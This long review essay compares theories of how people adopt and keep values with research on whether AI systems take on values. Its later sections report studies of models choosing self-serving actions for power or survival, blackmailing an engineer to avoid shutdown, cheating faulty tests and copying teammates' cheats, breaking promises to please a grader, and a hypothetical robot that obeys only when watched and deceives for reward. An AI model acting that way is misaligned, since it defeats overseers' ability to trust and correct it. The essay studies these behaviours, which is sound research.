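Contact may have kept these people active, or the most committed may have made more effort to stay in touch. The study also measured activism more than values. The applicants had supported civil rights from the start, so it can show how people sustain a commitment but not how they adopt a new one.

Like-minded company doesn't seem to fully explain why people keep their values. In a 1990 review of research on political attitudes, David Sears discussed what happens when people move to a place where most others disagree with them. According to the class notes, Newcomb and colleagues found in 1967 that people tended to keep their attitudes when their social environment changed, and Miller and Sears found the same in 1986 with more rigorous data. If people needed others to agree with them to keep a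 view, more of them should have changed their views.

The two explanations also overlap. A woman who turns down a suitor because of his politics has already adopted a value in some sense, since it guides an important choice. The man she later marries may help sustain that value, but he can't have caused it. This argument is weaker if she met her husband through her college friends and never considered his politics.

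A third possibility is that the women's views lasted because little happened to change them. Sears pointed out that a stable attitude may be strong, or may just have faced no pressure. Most adults' politics are fairly stable. Sears and Funk (1999) used data from 1,272 highly intelligent Americans who reported their party and ideology four times between 1940 and 1977. The correlation between their answers was about 0.80 from one survey to the next and about 0.65 over the full 37 years.

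If people's views had drifted at random between surveys, with each change adding to the last, the correlation should have fallen to about 0.51 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) after three intervals. The actual correlation was higher, which suggests that some of the changes were temporary or were measurement errors, and that people tended to return to their usual position. The Bennington women may have stayed liberal for the same reason that other adults stay conservative. On this account, a group's influence can last for decades if it reaches people when they are young and nothing later disturbs it.

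### A student who left for his wife

Lofland and Stark describe a man whose relationships conflicted with his beliefs. He was a newly married senior at a state university who began to accept the teachings of Moon's followers as he grew close to Lester and Miss Lee. His wife tried to accept the teachings too, but she seemed nervous and even ashamed at meetings. One night, before a prayer meeting, he announced in tears that he would have nothing more to do with the group. He still thought its message was probably true, and he didn't lose all belief in it until months later.

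His belief may have begun in friendship, but it lasted after he gave up his friends. It also didn't keep him in the group. This fits a distinction between joining a group and believing its doctrine, since his marriage determined his membership at once and his belief much later, if at all.

The months of lingering belief can support either view. On the belonging view, the belief died slowly because nobody was left to support it and he lived with someone who had never shared it. It could also have faded because he finally had time to think about the doctrine away from people who wanted him to accept it, which would fit the understanding view. Lofland and Stark don't report what happened in those months, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

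Minnie Mae, one of Bertha's friends, recalled that when a convert began to doubt, firmer believers helped that person through the "attack of Satan." The student no longer had anyone to help him in this way.

Doctrine can also help a convert keep his beliefs when they threaten a relationship. A soldier who had recently converted wrote to tell his family, and his mother replied by calling him a fanatic. He was deeply hurt, but then decided that he was sharing in the rejection Jesus had suffered, and he remembered Miss Lee's warning that the road would become more difficult. His mother's disapproval might have weakened a belief that depended on her, but he took it as a reason to keep his. He was also comparing himself with other members who had been through the same thing, so his new attachments may have helped him as much as the doctrine did.

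### Leaving an extremist group and leaving its ideas

Researchers who study extremism distinguish disengagement, which means giving up violence or leaving a violent group, from deradicalization, which means giving up the beliefs that supported it. Peace Science Digest quotes a definition under which people can disengage and keep their values, as long as they stop trying to achieve change through violence. If radical values depended only on membership, former members should lose them soon after leaving.

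The University of Oslo's *Pathways out of violent right wing extremism* describes interviews with ten Canadians who had left right-wing extremist groups. Their most common reason for leaving was disillusionment with the movement, followed by burnout and the birth of a child. Most still held radical beliefs. A few were ashamed of these beliefs, but most embraced them, and one said the only difference was "less overt racism."

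Most of the ten had also begun to doubt their views before they left. Some described visiting a Holocaust museum, and most had worked with people of other races, away from other members of the movement. So some people began to doubt their beliefs while they were still members, yet held on to them after leaving. Contact with co-workers may have changed their minds by giving them new evidence about people they had been taught to hate, or by giving them new friends.

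Ten people are too few to show how common any of this is, and they had volunteered to talk about leaving. Former members may also keep in touch with active members, which other researchers have found to be one of the difficulties of leaving. If they do, their beliefs haven't really survived the loss of the group.

After someone leaves a group, their beliefs and allegiance can both change within months. The terrorism researcher Anne Speckhard interviewed Ibn Omar, a 14-year-old who had been willing to become a suicide bomber for the Islamic State (ISIS) but escaped to Turkey because his parents insisted. He said he went on believing that ISIS was good for about seven months. For at least six months after that, he no longer saw the group as a positive force. Then ISIS operatives in Turkey persuaded him to help them take back his home from Kurdish forces, and a land mine killed him on the way.

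His belief, like the married student's, lasted for months after he left the group. His return is harder to interpret, because the operatives may have revived his faith in ISIS, or he may have rejoined the group for the sake of his home, without believing in its cause again.

Other people lose the ideology while they are still surrounded by it. HSToday's *Coming to ISIS was the best deradicalization I could have* reports interviews with captured ISIS members, some of whom were disillusioned as soon as they joined. Others turned against the group over time, without any formal deradicalization programme. For those who were disillusioned immediately, meeting the group seems to have destroyed the image that attracted them. This fits the claim that understanding can put people off, and it counts against the idea that living among believers is enough to sustain belief.

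Prisoners have a reason to say they have changed, since it may help them get out. But devoted ISIS members in the same prisons encourage others to keep the faith and threaten those who denounce the group. Renouncing ISIS in front of them is risky, so it is more convincing than doing so privately to an interviewer.

These cases show what can happen but not how often. CREST's *A systematic review of post-2017 research on disengagement and deradicalisation* screened more than 83,000 documents and found only 95 reports that met its criteria. Interviews with former members have the same selection problem as interviews with converts, because they leave out people who had similar doubts but stayed. START, an American research centre on terrorism, addressed this with case studies of 50 far-right extremists, only half of whom had left their groups.

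### What starts a value and what sustains it

The Bennington women are the best evidence that people can adopt a value partly out of attachment to others and keep it without them. By 1960 the women were about twenty years out of college, and many of the friends and teachers whose respect they had wanted must no longer have been in their lives. Their views could still have depended on approval in another form, such as pride in being a certain kind of person. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learner, which rewarded itself after its caregiver left, shows this is possible in principle.

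A value adopted through understanding can also come to depend on belonging. A person might become convinced of a religion by reading, join a congregation, and after ten years stay mainly because all their friends are there. If they then moved away and stopped believing, that would not show that friendship had converted them.

Why people adopt a value and why they keep it are separate questions that need separate evidence. If a value survives the loss of the group, that doesn't show that reasons led the person to adopt it, as the understanding view holds, because they may have found those reasons later. Nor does a value's fading show that attachment led them to adopt it, as the belonging view holds.

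## Whether the human evidence applies to AI systems without a need to belong

The converts, recruits and fieldworkers in the earlier sections all grew up wanting other people's acceptance. An AI system may not want acceptance, so it might not respond to human values as those people did.

The argument in the opening section moved from people to machines. Some people come to hold a group's values because they understand them, so an AI system that understood human values would tend to hold them too. The objection has three steps:

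1. When people who understand a value come to hold it, a social drive does at least part of the work.
2. Some AI systems have no such drive, and nothing else in them does the same work.
3. Those systems could therefore understand human values perfectly and remain unmoved by them.

The first premise doesn't require the whole belonging view, because it is also true on the two-step view, in which affection only makes people willing to accept what they understand. The chatbot experiments don't refute it, since their participants all had social motives. The second premise is about machines, and whether it is true depends on how people build them.

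### How Approval Reward is supposed to work

If Steven Byrnes is right about Approval Reward, the first premise is true. In his account, evolution gave the brain a fixed set of rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry, and a system that learns how to get them. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) sorts some social rewards by whether the brain treats another person as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about us.

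| | They are thinking about us | They are not thinking about us |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, or someone we admire | Approval Reward: we want them to be pleased with us | Sympathy Reward: we want them to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation Reward: we want to pick a fight | Schadenfreude Reward: we want them to suffer |

Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If the man in the commune mends a coat while a friend he admires watches, her pleasure gives him a positive signal and her disgust a negative one.

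The signal also fires when nobody is there, which Byrnes explains with the example of a spider. Evolution could build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a large spider, but not one that detects a spider hidden behind the sofa. If only visible spiders triggered the alarm, people would learn to stop it by shutting their eyes. Byrnes thinks part of the brain learns to predict the alarm, and its prediction can set the alarm off when a person only believes a spider is near. An article in the magazine Asterisk describes these learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors.

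In the same way, the man can get a faint version of the reward by picturing his friend's approval. Byrnes suspects many people do this thousands of times a day without noticing. The imagined observer can even be a fictional character.

He explains pride the same way. When people think about themselves, they tend to imagine how they look from outside, so they come to want to have the desires that their friends and idols would admire. Someone whose friends admire walkers will see a solitary walk as what he really wants and reading in bed as a bad habit, but would see them the other way round if his friends were bookish. People then take pride in following their group's norms and in punishing those who break them.

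Byrnes argues that an ordinary reward would not have this effect. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for the effort of obeying a rule, and a person who sees it obey secretly presses a button that gives it 3 points. Obeying then earns 2 points when someone is watching and −1 when nobody is, while disobeying always earns 0. A robot that can tell whether it is being watched will learn to obey only when it is. It then has what Byrnes calls a "desire to be noticed following the rules", and it will deceive people if that gets the button pressed. If the person pressed the button openly, the robot might come to want the button itself and try to seize it.

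Now suppose the robot also gets 1.5 points whenever it obeys and imagines someone approving. Obeying when no one is watching is then worth a net 0.5 points, so the robot keeps obeying. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learner carried on in the same way, but they had designed the internal reward into it. Byrnes's point is that someone would have to design such a reward.

The theory has some indirect support. According to Asterisk, a 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the regions where Byrnes places most of the innate rewards. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird remembers from its tutor, so a brain can reward itself by comparing its behaviour with a memory. Neither finding shows that people have an approval circuit, and the details of the theory are far from validated. Mauter and Liljeholm's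 gambling experiments with strangers found no sign that agreement was rewarding.

Byrnes also thinks that sociopaths have very weak Approval Reward and Sympathy Reward. If so, they are the closest human equivalent of the machine in the objection, because some of them understand what other people value well enough to exploit it. But people call someone a sociopath partly for lacking the feelings that the theory is meant to explain, so this example illustrates the theory more than it tests it. Byrnes suspects that the root cause is low physical arousal. Researchers could measure arousal separately and see whether it predicts who understands a norm but takes no pride in following it.

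### Three kinds of AI system

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes says that whether future AI systems would have anything like Approval Reward depends on how they work.

Systems built on language models behave to some extent as if they care what others think of them. These models learn largely by imitating human writing, and human writers do care. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes doesn't take a side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI that can work out for itself how to do almost anything. That forecast is contested, and today's leading general-purpose systems are built on language models, so language models are the most important case at present, even though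 he sets them aside.

Byrnes expects reinforcement-learning agents to have no Approval Reward unless programmers build it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Nearly all the reward functions in the research literature respond to what an agent does, not what it thinks. Even an exact copy of this human drive might work differently in a machine that doesn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society.

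Byrnes sees no way to fit Approval Reward into ideal utility maximizers, which are theoretical agents that always choose whatever best achieves their goals. Such an agent that wants to cure cancer also wants to keep wanting to, because it would cure less cancer if it stopped. It would therefore see a change in its values as a threat, however well it understood the new ones. People often welcome such changes. Byrnes thinks this is because they judge their own desires by what the people they admire would think, and those people may admire someone who grows. If he is right, a social drive explains why people are open to new values at all, as well as which ones they adopt.

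The first two cases overlap, because developers also train language models with reinforcement learning. In July 2026, Byrnes argued that imitation was still the main source of the models' abilities. Even so, later rewards can change how a system uses the abilities it got from imitation.

### Building the drive on purpose

The same month, Byrnes published notes on how programmers might give a brain-like AI system human-like social drives. He would leave out the two hostile rewards. He would not rely on Sympathy Reward alone, because a system that only wanted people to feel good might put everyone on a heroin drip. Approval Reward could restrain it by making it proud of respecting what people want.

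Byrnes worries that this pride depends on at least a slim chance of getting caught. People tempted to lie may imagine the shame of discovery, but a vastly more capable system could be certain that nobody would find out. If it wanted real admiration, it could also brainwash people into feeling it. But someone who tries to live up to a fictional hero can't gain anything by manipulating the hero. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers set them up correctly.

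He describes two ways a person might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the first, Bob's friends admire wine lovers, so he becomes one, which resembles the belonging view. In the second, Bob already loves wine, comes to admire other people who love it, and then takes pride in being like them. This is closer to what Kelman called internalization, because the new identity comes from something Bob already cared about.

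Byrnes prefers the second route for AI. A system that learned honesty by seeking one person's approval would probably learn to seem honest, because seeming honest earns the approval. A system that disliked being confused might instead come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth. Byrnes gives approval a central place in human values, but his preferred plan for AI relies on a liking that comes before approval. He has not tested any of this, and he expects even this plan to fail, though he thinks the alternatives are worse.

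### Objections to Approval Reward

Some readers of Byrnes's work think his concept of approval-seeking is too broad. He uses it to explain why someone saves up for a car, saying that the saver feels proud straight away. He also thinks people who rebel against their society's norms are nearly always following the norms of someone else they admire. If conformists, rebels and solitary savers all count as seeking approval, it is hard to say what evidence would contradict the theory.

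Another reader suggested that deferring to a community is a learned strategy. Nobody can work out every consequence of an act, so asking what one's community would approve of is a sensible shortcut, and an AI system with no social drive could learn it too. This is a good reply to the second premise of the objection, because it describes something other than a social drive that could lead a system to defer. But a strategy lasts only while it is useful. A traveller who tips in a restaurant she will never visit again may be following a habit that benefits her in general, but a system that could tell exactly when tipping was to its benefit would not tip there.

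A third objection is that people often seek approval only from their own group. They can treat outsiders as obstacles or resources without feeling that they have let anyone down. Byrnes's theory allows for this, since the brain's friend-or-enemy setting can make another person's pain pleasurable. *Social drives 1* also explains how sympathy can encourage neglect. Seeing someone suffer is unpleasant, and people can escape the feeling by helping, looking away, or deciding that the sufferer is unimportant or an enemy.

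Giving an AI system a need to belong wouldn't determine whose values it adopted. It might seek the approval of its developers, or of other AI systems, and ignore everyone else. That need may still play a role in how people adopt values, despite this objection.

People may also be able to choose their imagined audience. One reader of Byrnes's post reported that he had replaced the person whose approval he imagined with a fictional character he chose. He said he then began to feel proud of selfish acts, a feeling he had almost never had before. This is a single anonymous report, but an AI system that could edit its own workings might make such a change much more easily.

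A different reply is that AI systems don't need human motives to be safe. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI system's motives only need to produce safe behaviour in situations where it could do serious harm. That may be true, but this reply no longer relies on human cases. A system could behave safely because it follows a rule, without holding the value behind the rule.

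### Training as a substitute for approval

Even a system with no need to belong gets feedback during training. The comment *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard* argues that developers can use this feedback to correct bad preferences as well as false beliefs, because they choose the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The comment is a reply to people who doubt that AI will share human values, who sometimes argue that the world corrects only false beliefs. In their view, an engineer who is wrong about the strength of a bridge may see it collapse, but nothing in nature punishes someone for a preference such as liking vanilla ice cream.

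On this view, training could do for an AI system what praise and blame do for a child. Developers already do something similar when they have people compare a language model's answers and then train the model to give the preferred kind more often. In an older comment on *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, a reader wrote that language models already understood human values as people express them in words. The reader thought such training also aligned the models' answers reasonably well with those values, even on examples the models had probably not seen before.

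Answers that match people's values are evidence of at least compliance, but they don't show which of Kelman's three processes produced them. Training can directly correct a system's behaviour but not its reasons. Two systems might give the same honest answer, one because it values honesty and the other because honest answers score well. Both would have the same loss until they met a case where a lie scored better, and then the second would get a lower loss by lying.

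Byrnes's argument about the robot also has a gap when applied to language models. The robot keeps learning, so it can discover that nobody rewards it for obeying unwatched and gradually stop. *Social drives 1* describes a learner of this kind, whose desires disappear when they no longer predict reward. If developers stop training a model before release, it can't unlearn a value in this way, even if nobody ever rewards it again. Its behaviour when unwatched then depends on what it learned while it was always being scored. It may have learned to be honest or to please the scorer, and the reward alone doesn't determine which.

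### Learning values by taking part

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, point out that a language model processes countless conversations early in training without taking part in any. They see this as a problem because, they argue, people develop values such as empathy and trust by taking part in relationships rather than observing them.

Aydin and colleagues propose rewriting the training text as the experience of a single "I". The model would read about an "I" reading *Moby Dick*, rather than just the novel itself. It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also teaches care for the land, and simple lessons would come before hard moral dilemmas. Existing models could do the rewriting. They hope this would make knowledge and values much harder to separate, so that a model couldn't easily use its skills against its values.

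They report no experiments, and "taking part" involves less for a model than for a person. The model would learn to predict scripted conversations in which the "I" is a student, friend or relative, but nobody would react to anything it did. In one of their sample scripts, the grandfather says that if you are kind to others, they will be kind to you. That reason for being kind holds only while others are kind in return. Researchers could test the idea by training one model on first-person scripts and another on the same material in the third person, then comparing what the models do when following the lesson puts them at a disadvantage.

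Gillian Hadfield, an economist who taught law for decades, also thinks that values are social, but she concludes that an AI system needs what she calls normative competence, the ability to enter any community and work out its rules, particularly by noticing what its members punish. In *Alignment is social* (2025), she argues that developers shouldn't try to extract a fixed set of values from people and put them into a machine, because groups constantly settle and revise what counts as acceptable, as they did with mask-wearing during the pandemic.

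One of her examples is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. It knocks over any vase in its path, because nothing in its training concerned vases. A human worker on the same terms walks round the vase. The worker imagines losing the job, getting a bad reputation or not being invited to parties.

Normative competence is a form of understanding that doesn't require adopting the values understood. An undercover officer needs a great deal of it. The worker in the example may not care about the vase, but does care about jobs and parties. A robot that could predict all those consequences would still need a reason to care about them. Hadfield suggests one when she discusses letting people sue AI agents directly, as they can sue corporations, and seize their assets. An agent that needed money for its work would then have something to lose.

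Byrnes doubts that punishment would be enough. His rough guess is that about 99% of people want to follow and enforce norms for their own sake, which leaves only a few for institutions to control. If nearly all AI agents followed norms only when they benefited from doing so, the agents responsible for enforcement would cheat too. Hadfield's approach could work without adopted values if institutions remain strong enough that agents gain nothing by cheating, but Byrnes thinks institutions have never been that strong.

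### What each position predicts for a network

These positions make different predictions about a network that only reads about human values and one that people also reward.

| Position | The network only reads | People also reward the network |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding view | It tends to adopt the values with the best reasons behind them | Reward adds little, and may do harm if people reward bad reasons |
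| Belonging view | It can describe values but doesn't adopt them | It adopts what people reward only if the reward works on it as approval works on people |
| Two-step view | It understands values without accepting them | It may accept them if reward does the work of attachment, including any it has misunderstood |
| Byrnes's account | It imitates people who care about approval, and so behaves somewhat as they do | Ordinary reward teaches it to be seen complying, unless its own thoughts can also trigger the reward |
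| Substitute-reward argument | It learns what people value, but nothing corrects its preferences | It adopts the values that training consistently rewards |

Good behaviour from the first network would not be enough to confirm the understanding view, because it learned from people who had social drives and may be copying the results of those drives. A better test is to have it read equally detailed accounts of a humane outlook and a cruel one, then give it choices that favour neither. If its choices depend on understanding, it should lean towards the outlook with better reasons, whichever character it is playing, whereas if it is only imitating, it should follow that character's outlook.

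The important choices for the second network are those it makes when it has good reason to think nobody will see or score them. Even these can mislead, because a network that has learned to please an imagined judge may behave well when unobserved, as a person who has learned to feel pride does.

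## What language models do when they read about values or are rewarded for pleasing others

Researchers can run experiments on language models that they could never run on converts or recruits. They can choose what a model reads and what earns it a reward, and they can train two copies that differ in only one respect. There are three main ways to change how a model tends to behave:

- **Training on text:** the model predicts the next word of a document, and the training process adjusts the model's internal settings, called weights, to improve its predictions.
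- **Training by reward:** the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model.
- **Material in the prompt:** the model reads instructions, examples or messages before it answers. Its weights stay the same, so the effect ends once that material is gone.

These correspond only roughly to reading about a group, winning its approval and keeping its company, because every language model first learns from text written by people with social drives.

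### Reading first-person reactions

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that learns someone's reactions also picks up the belief behind them. They started from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that a single belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes what people notice, how they explain events and whether they try.

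The researchers trained ten models on sets of about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set expressed one of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. The reactions almost never named the belief. The models then answered a questionnaire that offered six replies to each question, one for each belief. Before training, they picked each belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training, they picked the trained belief on 31% to 41% of questions about topics the training had not covered, such as how to cope with a problem or why it had happened.

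Their behaviour on unrelated tasks changed too. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models with the "incapable" training said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models with the "capable" training. The training data contained no such questions, so the training had changed more than how the models talked.

The effect also depended on whose reactions they were. In one model, the trained belief rose by 22.0 points when the sentences appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 points when they appeared as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 points when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. This gives some support to Aydin and colleagues' proposal to rewrite training text as the experience of an "I". But the same sentences in a first-person thought record raised the belief by only 13.8 points, less than Sam's thoughts did. Wu and colleagues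 conclude that the larger rise comes from the model producing the reactions as its own replies, not from reading the word "I".

These are beliefs about the self, not values, and the researchers use "belief" to mean only a pattern of responses. Most of the changes in behaviour also appeared when the researchers described the belief in the prompt instead of training the models. The training may therefore have given the models a character to play, although the character partly persisted when the researchers gave them a different role.

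### Reading about how AI systems behave

Other researchers have trained models on documents about AI systems and then watched for the behaviour the documents described. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses a model that learned facts about a hypothetical AI assistant and then acted as that assistant without seeing any examples. It also cites evidence that training models on documents about reward hacking makes them do it. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

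The largest controlled test is by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models from scratch and varied how roughly 1% of the training text portrayed AI. Each model then chose between an action its developers would want and one that served the AI's own power or survival. Models trained on ordinary web text chose the self-serving action 45% of the time. Extra documents about badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. The good documents also lowered the rate on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, while the bad ones made no difference there. After all the models had received the same further training as assistants, those trained on ordinary text still chose the self-serving action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for those given the good documents.

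The understanding view predicts that a network that only reads will lean towards the values with the best reasons behind them. This lopsided result seems to support that prediction, but it may have other explanations. Ordinary web text already contains a lot about dangerous AI, so the extra bad documents may have added little. The documents also showed AI systems making the choices, so the models could have imitated them.

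*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, provides better evidence that reasons matter. The researchers tested Claude, the company's model, in fictional dilemmas where it could do something unethical, such as blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on thousands of examples in which an assistant behaved well in similar dilemmas cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have) and stories about admirable AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

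People who think reasons change values would hope to see this. But a model that learns to write out ethical reasoning before it acts may be imitating a thoughtful character, and the reasoning may then steer the action.

Reasons made much less difference once models were rewarded for breaking the rules. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a model the same rules in three versions. One gave no reasons, another said the model's constitution required the rules, and the third derived most of them from American interests. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking some of the rules. The models learned to break them, and the reasons they had been taught made little difference. National interest is an odd reason not to harm people, so this was a poor test of good reasons. The models also often argued in their written reasoning that a rule did not cover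 the request in front of them. On the belonging view, people do something similar when they find reasons for what their group already rewards.

### Endorsing a value and acting against it

A model could describe itself as holding a value without acting on it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of this in an invented world where the model has to choose a ship and crew for a trading run. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and others read about dispatchers who maximize profit. The documents came to 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words). All the models then practised on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice, so they could not learn from the examples which principle to follow.

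When the principles later conflicted, the models that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the models that had read about profit chose profit 92% of the time. The charter group kept choosing the charter's crew even as that crew became more expensive. They did fairly well on the usual test of adoption, which is whether a value guides choices when following it requires a sacrifice.

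The researchers then changed 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, to favour the opposite principle. The charter models followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, and less often when following it required a greater sacrifice. In conversation, however, they still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as much as before. In a related experiment that trained models by reward, they sometimes quoted the charter in their reasoning and then chose profit anyway.

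So a model can keep describing its values the same way while its choices change. Imitation explains the collapse better than adoption does, because a few examples of what a dispatcher does outweighed a huge amount of reading about what dispatchers value. People can also abandon their values under pressure, but it would be strange for a committed egalitarian to switch to pursuing profit after seeing 164 colleagues do it, and to keep praising equality without noticing the contradiction.

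The results also count against the idea that reading favours principles with better reasons behind them. Reading about profit worked as well as reading about equality, and contrary examples weakened its effect less, with profit-seeking falling from 92% to 46%. However, each model read about only one principle, so none had to compare the two.

Kutasov and colleagues noticed that after learning the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. They take this to mean that the models had not fully identified with the character they had read about.

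### Picking out a value and playing someone who holds it

Accurate description is the easiest kind of understanding to test in a model. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 real dilemmas from Reddit about jobs, money, marriage and similar matters. They had language models write possible actions that expressed different values. When they named a value and asked four models to pick the action that best reflected it, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average.

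The researchers then told the same models to act as a person who strongly held that value. Accuracy fell, most of all for Google's Gemini, which lost 3.9 points on average and 6.6 on questions about achievement. Huang and colleagues see this as a gap between knowing a value and acting on it. They found another gap between the values ten models reported on a questionnaire and the choices those models made in the dilemmas. The correlation was only 0.32, though it was not much higher among 47 people, at 0.41.

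Role-play is a weak test of whether a model has adopted a value. A person who prizes achievement doesn't make every decision about a sick parent or a flatmate with achievement in mind, so a model that sometimes picks another action may be playing the part well. A perfect score wouldn't show adoption either, since an actor can play a miser convincingly without being one. The researchers also asked the models to hold the value, so the answers partly measure how well the models follow instructions.

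Evidence from inside the models supports this last point. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity when its answers expressed a value and when they did not, and took the difference. They did this first without any instruction about values, then after telling the model to prioritize the value. The two resulting patterns partly overlapped, so role-play draws on some of what produces a model's unprompted values. But the part found only under instruction made models more obedient in general, even in tasks such as translation, while the part found only without instruction made their answers more varied.

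Training a model to express one value also changes other parts of its behaviour. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained models to prefer whichever of two answers to a question expressed a chosen value, such as honesty or curiosity. They did this for 15 values. Training for one value also brought out related values and sometimes opposed ones. Every value made the models' language more human-like, and the models became more likely to validate and flatter users. A developer who rewards honesty may also get some flattery, perhaps because the sample answers share a pleasing tone.

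### Seeing other agents cheat

If AI systems pick up values from those they work with, a model should change when it works among others who behave differently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on cheating in teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to use special tricks to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

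This looks like Deutsch and Gerard's students giving wrong answers to match their group. Vaid suggests that the accepted label acts as permission and so sets a group norm, but also that the record may simply show agents a method that works. Several of the experiments help to separate these explanations:

| What the agents saw | How many cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates and no cheat, only a sentence saying that code passing the tests is accepted | 30 of 68 |
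| A team with an empty record, without that sentence | 4 of 68 |
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 59 of 172 |
| Six honest teammates whose work had failed | 14% |

Agents cheated a good deal when given a single sentence about the rules, even with no teammates, which suggests that they were responding to information about what is allowed. They also copied cheats that had been rejected, which suggests that they were learning how to cheat as well. When honest teammates failed, agents had no cheater to copy, but they could see that honest work would not pass.

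There is less evidence that the agents wanted to fit in. Cheating did not rise when the cheating teammate recommended the trick in the team chat, but an honest teammate's warning cut it from 54 of 84 agents to 18. Agents copied a cheat slightly more often when it appeared as a teammate's work than when it appeared as their own earlier attempt (84 of 84 compared with 72), so the source may have mattered a little. But no teammate could exclude an agent or think less of it. To test for conformity, researchers could keep the rules and the record the same and vary only whether teammates will see an agent's work.

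Whatever the cause, the agents did not adopt a lasting value, and their weights never changed. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Evans-Pritchard's half-belief in witchcraft similarly ended when he left the Azande.

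Not every model followed the example of others. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw the accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Neither the understanding view nor the belonging view does much to explain why one model copies a cheat and another reports the faulty test. Differences in earlier training are a more likely reason.

### Siding with the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell an honest model from one that only seeks a good score. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while the leaders of OpenAI, the model's developer, insist on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. None of the documents showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

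Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives results for two versions of OpenAI's o3. They were saved early and late in a run of reward training that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
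|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the end of the run, the model's honesty and its trivial choices of coding style depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over users and OpenAI's leaders, though this trend was clearer on some tasks than others. Their leanings changed much less when the documents described a conflict only between users and leaders.

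Kelman would probably have called this compliance. But he varied whether the powerful speaker was watching, while Højmark and colleagues kept the grader present and changed its criteria. They suspect that a model of this kind would behave worse when unobserved, though this experiment doesn't show it. A person who complies also usually has a private opinion to go back to, and it isn't clear that the model has one.

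The score influenced the model more and more, which doesn't look much like a need to belong. A model that wanted to be accepted should have cared increasingly about its users and developers. The result fits Byrnes's prediction that ordinary reward teaches a system to be seen complying.

This result is less of a problem for the argument that training can replace approval, because nothing in this run consistently rewarded honesty. The outcome was better when Kutasov and colleagues did reward good conduct. They trained models on documents about the constitution and then rewarded them for avoiding harm, and the benefits of the documents lasted and in some respects grew. This fits the two-step view, but it is also consistent with the models learning from the documents what the grader would reward.

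### A test that separates content from approval

In most of these experiments, a model that responds to reasons would behave the same way as one that responds to approval. The chatbot experiments on people helped separate the two influences by removing the counterevidence and keeping the rest of the conversation. Researchers could do something similar with models by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues, who note that it can measure dispositions other than reward-seeking.

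Suppose researchers train four copies of a model on documents about a fictional shipping office, which has a rule that every crew gets a fair share of the work, even when another crew is cheaper. Two copies read good reasons for the rule, and two read documents of the same length that describe it without defending it. In each pair, one copy also reads that graders reward following the rule, and the other reads that graders reward ignoring it. No document shows an AI following or ignoring the rule. The copies then assign crews when fairness costs money and they have good reason to think nobody will score the result.

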